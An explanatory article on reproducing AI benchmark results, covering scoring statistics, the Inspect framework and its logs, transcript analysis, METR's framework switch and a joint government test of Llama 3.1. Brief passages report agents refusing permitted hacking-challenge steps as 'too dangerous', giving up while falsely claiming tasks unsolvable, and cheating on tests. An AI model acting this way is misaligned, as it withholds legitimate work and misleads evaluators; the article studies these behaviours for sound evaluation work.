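# Shared open-source evaluation frameworks and the reproducibility of AI test results

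## What it means to reproduce an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. An evaluation framework is the software that sends those tasks to the model, scores the outputs and logs the run. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders have good reason to check them. Shared open-source frameworks should make that easier, since everybody can run the same code. The UK AI Security Institute released one, Inspect, in May 2024 (*Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency that ran until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

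Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions, and a government institute has to decide whether to rely on the figure. The model alone did not produce that number. The following went into it as well:

- the exact model version, since developers update models without always changing the name
- the model provider, meaning the company or server through which the evaluator called the model
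- the version of the benchmark, and whether the evaluator ran all of it
- the prompt, down to the spacing
- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words
- for agents, the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop wrapped around the model) and the sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent's commands run)
- the scorer
- the number of runs behind the average

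Evaluators run even simple benchmarks differently. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is about as simple as a benchmark gets. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public code libraries that run it and finds four different prompts and default randomness settings of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Prompt wording makes little difference to recent reasoning models on a test like this, according to Epoch AI. Scoring choices can matter more. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, differ by several percentage points depending on whether the evaluator averages over questions or over subjects.

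### Replay, rerun and reimplementation

The institute could start with a replay, which means recomputing the 60% from the developer's recorded outputs without calling the model again. A replay catches arithmetic errors and, if the institute reads the outputs, a scorer that marks right answers wrong. It doesn't show whether the model would produce those outputs again. For that the institute needs a rerun, which uses the same code, settings and model to generate new outputs. It could also try a reimplementation, which means writing its own code for the benchmark and running that. If the reimplementation also gives a score near 60%, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the developer's code. If the score is very different, the cause will be hard to find because it could be any line of either program.

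Computer scientists already have words for this, and have managed to use them both ways round. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery, defines three terms:

| ACM term | Who repeats the work, and with what | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The original researchers repeat their own computation | A developer rerunning its own test |
| Reproducibility | An independent group uses the authors' own artifacts | Rerun |
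| Replicability | An independent group builds its own artifacts | Reimplementation |

ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match other sciences. Older papers may therefore use "replicated" for what ACM now calls "reproduced". ACM has no separate term for a replay. Since it counts raw experimental data among the artifacts, a replayed result could arguably be called "reproduced" too, although a replay is a much weaker check than a rerun.

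Studies of commercial models are even harder to fit into these definitions. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five were complete enough to run. The team fully reproduced none of them; two seemed partly reproducible and three did not. They note that their work fits neither ACM definition well, because the model may have changed since the original study but they built nothing independently. These were academic studies, so the failure rate doesn't apply directly to developers' benchmark reports. But 13 of the 18 failed because their materials were incomplete, before randomness in the model could matter, and a shared framework can help with missing materials.

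Even with a shared framework, outsiders can't reproduce an evaluation if they can't get access to the model. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Meta's first Llama paper, which had to copy Google's published scores for PaLM and DeepMind's for Chinchilla because neither model was public.

### How close is close enough

Say the institute does get access, reruns the test and scores 56%. Did the developer exaggerate? That depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

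$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. With a score of 0.6 on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 53% to 67%; intervals calculated this way should contain the true value about 95 times in 100. With 2,000 questions the standard error would drop to 1.1 points.

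The formula treats the 200 questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, so the "true value" is the model's score on the whole pool. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which summarises its guidance on evaluation statistics, calls this "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from "benchmark accuracy", the score on exactly these questions. A rerun uses the same questions, so its score can differ only because of randomness in the model's answers. A model that answered identically every time would get 60% on every rerun, but the formula would still give a standard error of 3.5 points.

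Miller works through a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% to 100%. Two thirds of the score's variance (the square of the standard error) then comes from the model's own randomness, and one third from the choice of questions. If the same split holds for the 200-question test, the difference between two honest runs has a standard error of about 4 points, so a rerun at 56% would not be evidence of exaggeration. The institute could get a more precise result by asking each question several times and averaging. In Miller's example, four answers per question halve the total variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it.

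The simple formula for the standard error also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a maths benchmark, contains the same problems in several languages, so a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this correlation on real data, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Many readers never see a standard error. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

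Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to get rid of the noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature, because the change can move the score itself. Temperature is the sampling setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next word. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly on a true/false test ranges evenly across the questions from one third to certainty. Normal sampling gives an average score of 67%. At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance was better than even and always gets it wrong otherwise, so the average rises to 75% even though the model itself hasn't changed. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical outputs in practice, because of the hardware and software that run the model.

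The scorer can also add noise. Evaluators often use a second language model to mark free-text answers, which is called model-graded scoring. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one such grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 full runs of a single configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools. Both the agent and the grader varied between runs, and the grader also regenerated its marking criteria, so the range can't be attributed to either one alone. A result published from a single run could have been off by ten points even if the evaluator had made no mistakes.

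Reproducing a result can also depend on a grader model that is no longer available, as with some of the mental-health chatbot benchmarks covered in *CARE-MH* (2026). When newer graders scored the same chatbot responses from one of these benchmarks, the scores differed substantially on nearly every measure. An institute that saved all the tested model's answers but lost the grader could therefore recompute the result only from the recorded grades.

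### Reproducible, comparable, valid

A score is reproducible if another party can get it again, within chance error. Two scores are comparable if the difference between them reflects the models and not the test set-up. Reproducible scores may not be comparable. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.04% with that of OpenAI's GPT-4, which *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) lists as 86.4%. But Google had used an elaborate prompting method for its own model, while GPT-4's score came from the standard method of showing the model five solved examples. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the standard method. All three scores might be reproducible, but which model ranks higher depends on which Gemini Ultra score a reader compares with GPT-4's.

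A reproducible result may still lack validity, meaning that the test doesn't measure what it claims to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service work. Its airline section includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. The benchmark counts an empty response to these requests as a success, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%. Because the do-nothing agent always gives the same empty response, rerunning the test should produce 38% every time, even though the score is useless as a measure of customer service.

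Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested, which is not true of τ-bench. Outcome validity means that a positive score indicates success, so a coding benchmark lacks it if a wrong patch can pass its tests. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

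A benchmark can also become less valid over time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the widely used coding benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that test material had leaked into training data, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Rerunning either benchmark with a shared framework would have reproduced its faults along with its scores.

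### Shared frameworks before Inspect

Before Inspect appeared, several groups had tried to standardise how benchmarks are run. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, built the lm-evaluation-harness in 2021 or earlier. Biderman and colleagues, who develop it, describe it as a library for running any benchmark on any model, with a default set-up for each task but no recommendation about which benchmarks matter. It reports standard errors by default and can save every output for later checking.

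Stanford's HELM followed with a more prescriptive design. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core test scenarios and ran 30 models on them with the same style of prompt. Before that, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised coverage to 96.0%, and the team published all raw prompts and outputs.

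With two frameworks and the benchmark's original code all in circulation, the same test could now produce three different scores. In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's software; Meta had adapted the original code from the benchmark's creators. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* put the same models through all three versions. Some of the results, in per cent:

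| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

In the third column, LLaMA-65B lost almost 15 points and Falcon-40B rose from third place to first. GPT-NeoX-20B, however, gained 7 points after scoring at the level of blind guessing (25%) in the first two columns.

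The prompts differed in small ways, like an added "Choices:" before the options or a missing line naming the subject. The scoring differed more. The original code picked whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, even if the model gave some other word a higher one. HELM had the model write its answer and gave credit only for the correct letter. EleutherAI's version compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it. All three methods are defensible, and all three results were called an "MMLU score".

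Volunteers then rewrote the EleutherAI version to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning its whole leaderboard. An MMLU score from the lm-evaluation-harness may therefore have been computed in either of two ways, depending on its date, so readers need to know the version of the code as well as the name of the framework. Hugging Face published the exact version of each program it had used.

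Evaluators who share a framework still have to decide which prompt is fair. Biderman and colleagues tried two common prompt styles on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Switching from the first style to the second raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%. Uniform prompts make for a controlled comparison, but they can understate the ability of a model that needs different prompting, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged about HELM. This is a problem for a safety tester checking whether a model can do something dangerous, who wants good elicitation, meaning prompts, tools and settings adjusted to bring out what the model can do.

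In 2024, Mai and Liang ran 25 models on the full MMLU for HELM to check the scores developers had reported, and 18 came within two points of the developer's figure. All eight closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored lower than reported, by as much as 5.0 points for Claude 2.1. The developers may have used set-ups that raised their scores, or HELM may have used one that lowered them, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The prompts also differed slightly between models, because Anthropic's interface rejected the standard format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 kept replying in full sentences until the testers added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

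## Inspect: how it works and who uses it

Inspect is a free Python package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An evaluator describes a test in a short file, then runs the file against a model from the command line. The *Inspect* documentation calls a test a "task" and lists three parts: a dataset of questions with correct answers, a solver that gets an answer to each question, and a scorer that grades the answers.

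One example in Inspect's documentation is HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday situations. The model reads the start of a description and picks the most plausible of four continuations. In an item about home pet groomers, the groomer trims a dog's hair with electric shears in one option and installs a sleeping pet in another. The example's file is about 30 lines long.

Suppose a developer runs ten of these questions on its new model, which gets seven right. The developer then sends the file to an outside team that wants to check the result.

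### One run, step by step

The file has Inspect load the questions from Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset. It also sets a fixed seed for shuffling the four options, so the outside team gets them in the same order as the developer did. It doesn't specify a version of the dataset, so if the dataset's owners replace a question, the outside team will test the model on the new one, probably without noticing. The developer typed the number ten and the model's name on the command line rather than in the file, so the outside team also needs a copy of the command.

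The solver is a single line, `multiple_choice()`, which turns the question and its options into a prompt and sends it to the model. The wording of the prompt is in the Inspect package, not in the developer's file. If that wording has changed between the developer's version of Inspect and the outside team's, the two teams will run slightly different tests. The example also leaves the temperature unset, so the model runs at whatever the default is.

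To connect Inspect to a model, the evaluator gives an address such as `openai/gpt-6-luna`, where the first part is the provider. Inspect then puts the request into that provider's format. It supports more than 20 providers, as well as models on the evaluator's own machines, so the outside team can run the same test on a rival's model by changing the address.

The team can't hold the model itself fixed. Several companies may serve the same open model, and evaluators can't assume that they all do it equally well. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, looks for a provider with "stable, correct inference" before it tests an open model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

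For a multiple-choice test, the scorer only has to compare letters. Free-text answers are harder to score. Inspect's `model_graded_fact()` function uses a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference answer. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, which evaluators could easily overlook. Two models compared this way have different graders, so their scores aren't comparable even though the code is identical. The evaluator can fix this by naming the same grader for every model. In the documentation's example, the grader's name is part of the command, which is one more reason to ask the developer for the command.

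With seven right out of only ten, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the developer may have asked each question several times. Inspect users call each attempt at a question an "epoch". The outside team would need to know how many epochs the developer ran, and whether it averaged the results or counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The team would also have to check for saved answers, because Inspect can store a model's responses and reuse them when the same request comes up again. This saves money, but a second run doesn't test the model again on any request answered from storage.

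Agent tests have more parts that can differ. In the documentation's example, a "capture the flag" challenge, the agent explores a Linux machine to find hidden text. The solver is now `react()`, a built-in agent that lets the model reason, use a tool, look at the result and repeat. The file gives the model two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code, and allows it three submissions and 30 messages. The commands run in a sandbox, here a Docker container. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the hidden text.

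The outside team can read most of this in the file. A developer who allowed only one submission would probably report a lower score for the same model, but anybody could see why. The container is less predictable. A separate file lists what to install in it, and if that list asks for the newest version of a program, the agent will have slightly different software next year. Inspect can also run complete outside agents, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, whose makers can update them without anybody changing Inspect or the task.

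### What is in the log and what isn't

Inspect saves a log of every run in a folder called `logs` by default, according to an older edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation. Inspect also includes a viewer that opens the log in a web browser. The log contains much of the information missing from the task file, such as the exact prompts, so the outside team doesn't have to guess what wording `multiple_choice()` used.

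Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, list what logs of AI systems can contain: inputs, outputs, tool calls, whatever the tools sent back, and details such as timestamps and error codes. Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect together with AISI, defines a standard record for transcripts. (A transcript is the part of a log that shows what the model saw and did.) The fields in Meridian Labs' *Capturing Transcripts* include the main model and its generation options, the agent and its settings, and the repeat number. For the HellaSwag run, the position is roughly this:

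| What the outside team may want to know | What the log offers |
|---|---|
| Which questions and prompts did the model get? | The full text |
| What did the model answer, and what score did it get? | Every response and score |
| What did an agent do? | Its tool calls and the results |
| Which software ran the test? | The code revision and package versions |
| Which model and settings did the developer ask for? | The model's name and the generation settings |
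| How did the model reason? | Only what the provider passes on |
| Did the provider change the model under the same name? | Nothing reliable |
| What hardware and numerical precision did the provider use? | Nothing |
| Had the model seen the questions in training? | Nothing |

With the log, the outside team can do a replay and set up a rerun with fewer guesses. But if the rerun gives four out of ten, the two logs will show different answers to identical prompts, and the team still won't know whether chance or a change on the provider's servers caused the difference.

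### Reading logs that are too long to read

Agent transcripts take much longer to read than a log of ten multiple-choice answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of them, and its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* puts a single transcript at the equivalent of dozens of pages. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and tool failures in a case study of 6,390 transcripts. An agent that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that tries and fails, so the pass rate alone would have hidden the refusals. This matters a lot to safety testers because a model that refuses may later comply with a better prompt.

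The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a tool for this kind of checking called Inspect Scout, an open-source library that searches logs in bulk. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a method for using it, and Dubois and colleagues give the full version. Their team includes researchers from AISI, METR, the RAND Corporation and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

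Their worked example starts with a disappointing score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, each of which the team had run ten times. The team didn't trust the score, and when they read some of the transcripts, they found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because different models refuse in different words.

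A language model, called a "scanner", classified each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). The scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 samples that a researcher had labelled by hand.

That's a very good result, but it's open to question. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner and in the next sentence gives the accuracy of Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model the figure belongs to. The labels came from one person. While checking the results, the team also noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable, and it rewrote the definition of "indirect refusal" to include this. Somebody else could reasonably count giving up as a lack of ability rather than a refusal, and would then report a different refusal rate from the same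 logs.

Scanners also make mistakes. Dubois and colleagues report that they sometimes start doing the task instead of reading about it, or report something that clearly isn't in the transcript. They can miss things in the middle of long texts, and some favour outputs from the same or similar models. The researchers recommend making the scanner cite the lines it relies on, and repeating the validation whenever the scanner model changes. They list as an open question how much a scanner's verdicts vary when it reads the same logs twice.

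### Transect

A new open-source package from AISI and Meridian Labs at least lets evaluators measure that variation. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the package turns a long agent run into a timeline. Some of the timeline comes directly from the records, such as when a human operator sent a message. A "judge" model generates the rest, mainly labels for what the agent was doing at each point. Each label links to its place in the transcript so that reviewers can check it.

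In the case study, an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper and generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agent ran in OpenClaw, a different piece of software whose transcripts Transect can also read. The main agent produced 580 outputs and delegated most of the work to 79 sub-agents. The judge labelled only two of those outputs as "hypothesising", compared with 56 as "reflecting". Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have come up with hardly any ideas, or that the judge may have missed them because it could give each output only one main label. They don't choose between these explanations.

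The team ran the judge five times on all 580 outputs, and it gave 474 of them (81.7%) the same activity label every time. For the other 106, a reviewer who had run the judge only once could have got a different label by running it again. A judge that makes the same mistake five times will also agree perfectly with itself. Transect shows one warning when average agreement falls below 80% and another when it rises above 95%. To check whether the labels are correct, the team would need labels from independent human experts, which the case study doesn't have.

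Claude Opus 4.7 was both the agent and the judge. Favouritism probably matters less when sorting activities into categories than when grading their quality, but a different judge would have been more reassuring. Transect lets several judge models label the same run separately. It can also replace the category names with neutral codes, while keeping the definitions, to test whether the judge was reacting to the names alone.

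Some of the case study's findings need no judge. The team looked up the references in the agent's paper in three public registries and could not confirm 18 of the 46, compared with 4 of 69 for the human-written paper on the same problem. Anyone with the two papers can repeat the check, though a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference.

The difference between a replay and a rerun applies to log analysis too. An outsider can reload Transect's stored labels and get the same report without calling a model. Asking the judge again may produce different labels, or it may return the old ones without notice because the judge's calls go through the same store of saved responses as Inspect's. Pilditch and colleagues tell users who want to measure how much the labels vary to start with an empty store. They also advise keeping the transcripts, the category definitions, the judge's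 settings, the stored results, and the versions of the software and models where available. The list is much the same as for the original test, so a dispute over a score can easily become a dispute over how to read its log, with the same items missing.

### Who uses Inspect

In November 2024, Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that aims to reduce extreme risks from advanced AI, announced that it was giving up its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists four disadvantages of the move: Apollo would lose control over design, use a more complicated tool than it needed, wait longer for new features, and spend weeks converting existing tests and finding new bugs. It also lists two advantages: Apollo would avoid solving the same problems as everybody else, and could share tests and expertise more easily.

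The argument about sharing matters most for reproducibility. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to port its tests into its partners' frameworks. Each port is a reimplementation, which can introduce errors. Two teams that use Inspect can send each other the task itself.

METR is at least as committed to Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations in a statement that AISI published in 2026. METR contributes code to Inspect and has built an open-source cloud platform on top of it. Outsiders still can't necessarily rerun METR's published results, partly because some of the tasks are private. METR also picks a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, runs every task six times, and has several people review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. To reproduce the results, a second team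 with the same software would have to make all of those choices the same way.

Spiegelmock's statement appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which announces a guide to the infrastructure around Inspect. AISI also says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but doesn't name them. Its account of Apollo's switch to Inspect is somewhat more favorable to Inspect than Apollo's own. AISI says Apollo switched "citing" features that would have taken months to build, specifically secure sandboxes and tools for looking inside models. In its own post, Apollo said it expected Inspect to add those features later.

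It is less clear which framework CAISI uses to run its tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* refers to its experience of building and using AI-based tools to catch agents that cheat on its tests, and one of its researchers co-wrote the guide to Scout, but this only shows an interest in the same methods.

AISI's announcement says that "companies" use Inspect but doesn't name any AI developer. According to the documentation, Inspect can call models and run coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone with an access key can do this, so it isn't evidence that the developers use Inspect themselves. One hacking task in Inspect Evals, the companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, is named `gdm_intercode_ctf`. The prefix suggests that Google DeepMind was involved, but the name doesn't establish who wrote the Inspect version or whether the company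 uses it for its own reports.

If a developer produced its published score with in-house code, an outsider who runs the Inspect version of the same benchmark is using a reimplementation and may get a different score, as happened with LLaMA-65B's three MMLU scores.

The Engineering Playbook has five parts. "Evaluate" is Inspect, "Isolate" covers sandboxes, and "Connect" is a layer between researchers and model providers that keeps an audit trail and controls costs. "Run" is the platform on which researchers work, and "Scale" explains how to host the largest open models on a supercomputer. AISI says that every team that attempts serious evaluation develops much of this from scratch and rarely documents it. "Scale" is especially relevant to the gaps in the log, because evaluators who host an open model on their own machines know exactly which model file, hardware and settings produced the answers.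 They can't do this with closed models, and hosting the largest open ones takes a great deal of computing power.

### Did the scores change when METR switched?

METR's move to Inspect from Vivaria, the framework it built in 2023, offers a rare test of whether the framework affects the results. METR published its first full set of Inspect results in January 2026 as "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed 50% of the time.

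Unfortunately, METR changed its tasks at the same time. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. These headline figures can't tell anyone what Inspect did. But METR also ran five models in both frameworks on the old tasks, and three of them in both frameworks on the new tasks. These are the time horizons in minutes:

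| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

On the old tasks, the change in time horizon after the switch to Inspect ranged from a 35% fall (GPT-4o) to a 34% rise (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The rise may well be noise, because the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes.

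METR therefore also compared the success rates task by task, which is a more sensitive test because each model attempts the same tasks in both frameworks. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. If the framework made no difference, two or more significant results out of five would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. So the framework probably did affect results on the old tasks. The effect seems to have been spread across many tasks and small on most of them, as only three individual tasks showed a significant difference.

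On the new tasks, the two frameworks give almost the same results, and o3 does slightly better in Inspect. METR concludes that the new software explains a "relatively small share" of the changes in its estimates, and that the new tasks and random noise explain most of them. This looks right for o3, whose time horizon rose by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 minutes in Inspect with the new tasks. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. The case is weaker for GPT-4o, whose time horizon fell by about 3 minutes whether METR changed only the tasks or only the framework. All of these differences are small compared with the error bars.

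METR suspects that the scaffold caused the drop for GPT-4o and o3, since the prompts in Vivaria seem to have suited these models slightly better. If so, the software itself may have had no effect. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, because the scaffold changed along with the framework. Evaluators who switch frameworks will often change both, so they can expect some models' scores to rise or fall slightly for reasons unrelated to ability.

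A few other details make the January figures harder to reuse. METR gave new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in its old series, partly because some were no longer available to the public. Two of the new estimates, for o1-preview and an early GPT-4, come from Vivaria, because METR ran the new tasks there before the models became unavailable. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis that had affected its measurements. The mistake wasn't in Inspect and presumably affected results from both frameworks alike, so the comparison should still hold. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can at least check for errors like this.

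### Which version of Inspect?

JJ Allaire created Inspect and led its development team at AISI. He has since founded Meridian Labs, and the current documentation credits both organisations. More than 240 people have contributed code.

Inspect's developers respond quickly to requests. During its trial in 2024, Apollo found that many features arrived the morning after it had asked for them. This is very helpful to users, but it also means that "we used Inspect" can refer to different software at different times. The Inspect Evals collection changes quickly too. AISI released *inspect-evals 0.22.0* on 25 September 2026 and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* on 23 November 2026, which is eight version steps in 59 days, or about one a week. Both releases are labelled "beta". A new release doesn't necessarily change any scores, but a correction to a scorer or a prompt can, as it did for MMLU in EleutherAI's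 framework.

The usual remedy is to pin the version: the developer records the exact release, and the outsider installs that one. The installation command in the documentation, `pip install inspect-ai`, doesn't specify a version, so it normally installs the newest. An outsider who runs it two months after the developer may get different code. To pin the HellaSwag test properly, the developer would have to fix the versions of Inspect, the task and the other packages they depend on, as well as the copy of the dataset. For the hacking challenge, it would also have to fix the container's contents. These steps don't fix the version of a model that runs on somebody else's server.

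Pinning also has drawbacks, because an old release keeps its bugs and may not work with newer models. An evaluator who tracks progress over several years will eventually have to change versions. The best way to do this is probably to run a few models on the same tasks in both versions and publish the differences, as METR did when it changed frameworks. Evaluators have to do this while the old models are still available, and some of METR's no longer were.

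## Three government institutes test one model and get different scores

In October and November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), the UK's AISI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the same benchmarks on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B and compared their scores. The test was a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that was about to hold its first meeting in San Francisco.

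The institutes used two frameworks, Inspect and Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that Singapore's institute also used in later exercises. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the purpose was to find out how joint testing works, not to learn anything new about the model. The institutes therefore didn't mind that the benchmarks, especially the first two, were probably too easy for it:

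- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words
- SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, some of which the passage doesn't answer
- MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 14 languages

Only the US institute ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US team wrote its worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, which may explain some of the gap. The other two benchmarks allow a comparison between institutes.

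### How a right answer scores zero

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore even used the same eight problems. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Institute | First score | Score after debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | no change reported |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | no change reported |

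GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, and the ± figures match one standard error under Miller's formula. Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score, a difference of about 86 questions. That is more than six times the standard error of the difference, so it can't be due to chance. The institutes traced the difference to output parsing and token limits.

The model answers a GSM8K question with several lines of working and then a number. The scorer uses only the number, so a small piece of code called the parser has to find it. Suppose the correct answer is 1200 and the solved examples all end with "The answer is" and a number. A parser that looks for this phrase finds nothing if the model ends with "So the farm earns 1,200 dollars a year". A parser that takes the last number in the text picks up 100 if the model adds "which is 100 dollars a month". Even a parser that finds "1,200"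 can cause an error under exact-match scoring, because "1,200" and "1200" are different strings.

A token limit is a cap on the length of the model's output. If the cap is 200 tokens and the reasoning takes 250, the output stops before the model gives its answer. The parser then finds no answer, or it takes a number from the middle of the reasoning. Step-by-step prompts make this more likely because they produce longer outputs.

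Faults like these usually lower a score, since a parser rarely turns a wrong answer into the right number. If Singapore's first set-up only lost right answers, it lost about one in 15. The Network doesn't say which of the two faults affected Singapore or which institute used which framework, so the result isn't evidence against either Moonshot or Inspect.

After the correction, Singapore and the US differed by 0.2 points, or about three questions. The UK was still 1.6 points below the US. That gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, and the real chance error should be smaller because both institutes used the same questions, so something other than chance probably contributed. The most obvious possible cause is that the UK apparently used a different set of eight solved problems, but the institutes didn't publish a test of this. They described the updated results as "aligned",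 which is reasonable for most purposes.

### A gap that nobody needed to fix

The scores on SQuAD 2.0 were even further apart. This time the teams had written different prompts on purpose, to see how much the prompt would matter:

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
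| US | 0 | yes | prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference answer. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so the answer scores 0.8. When the passage doesn't contain an answer, any reply that doesn't state this scores zero.

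A model can therefore find the right answer and still lose marks for being wordy. The US team spent extra time adapting its prompt to this benchmark, and its prescriptive instructions could easily have included one to be brief, though the Network doesn't give the wording. The US also used step-by-step reasoning and the UK didn't, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 9.4-point gap between them came from the reasoning and how much from the instructions. The UK and Singapore scored 4.2 points apart. Their tests differed mainly in the four solved examples, though they may also have used different software.

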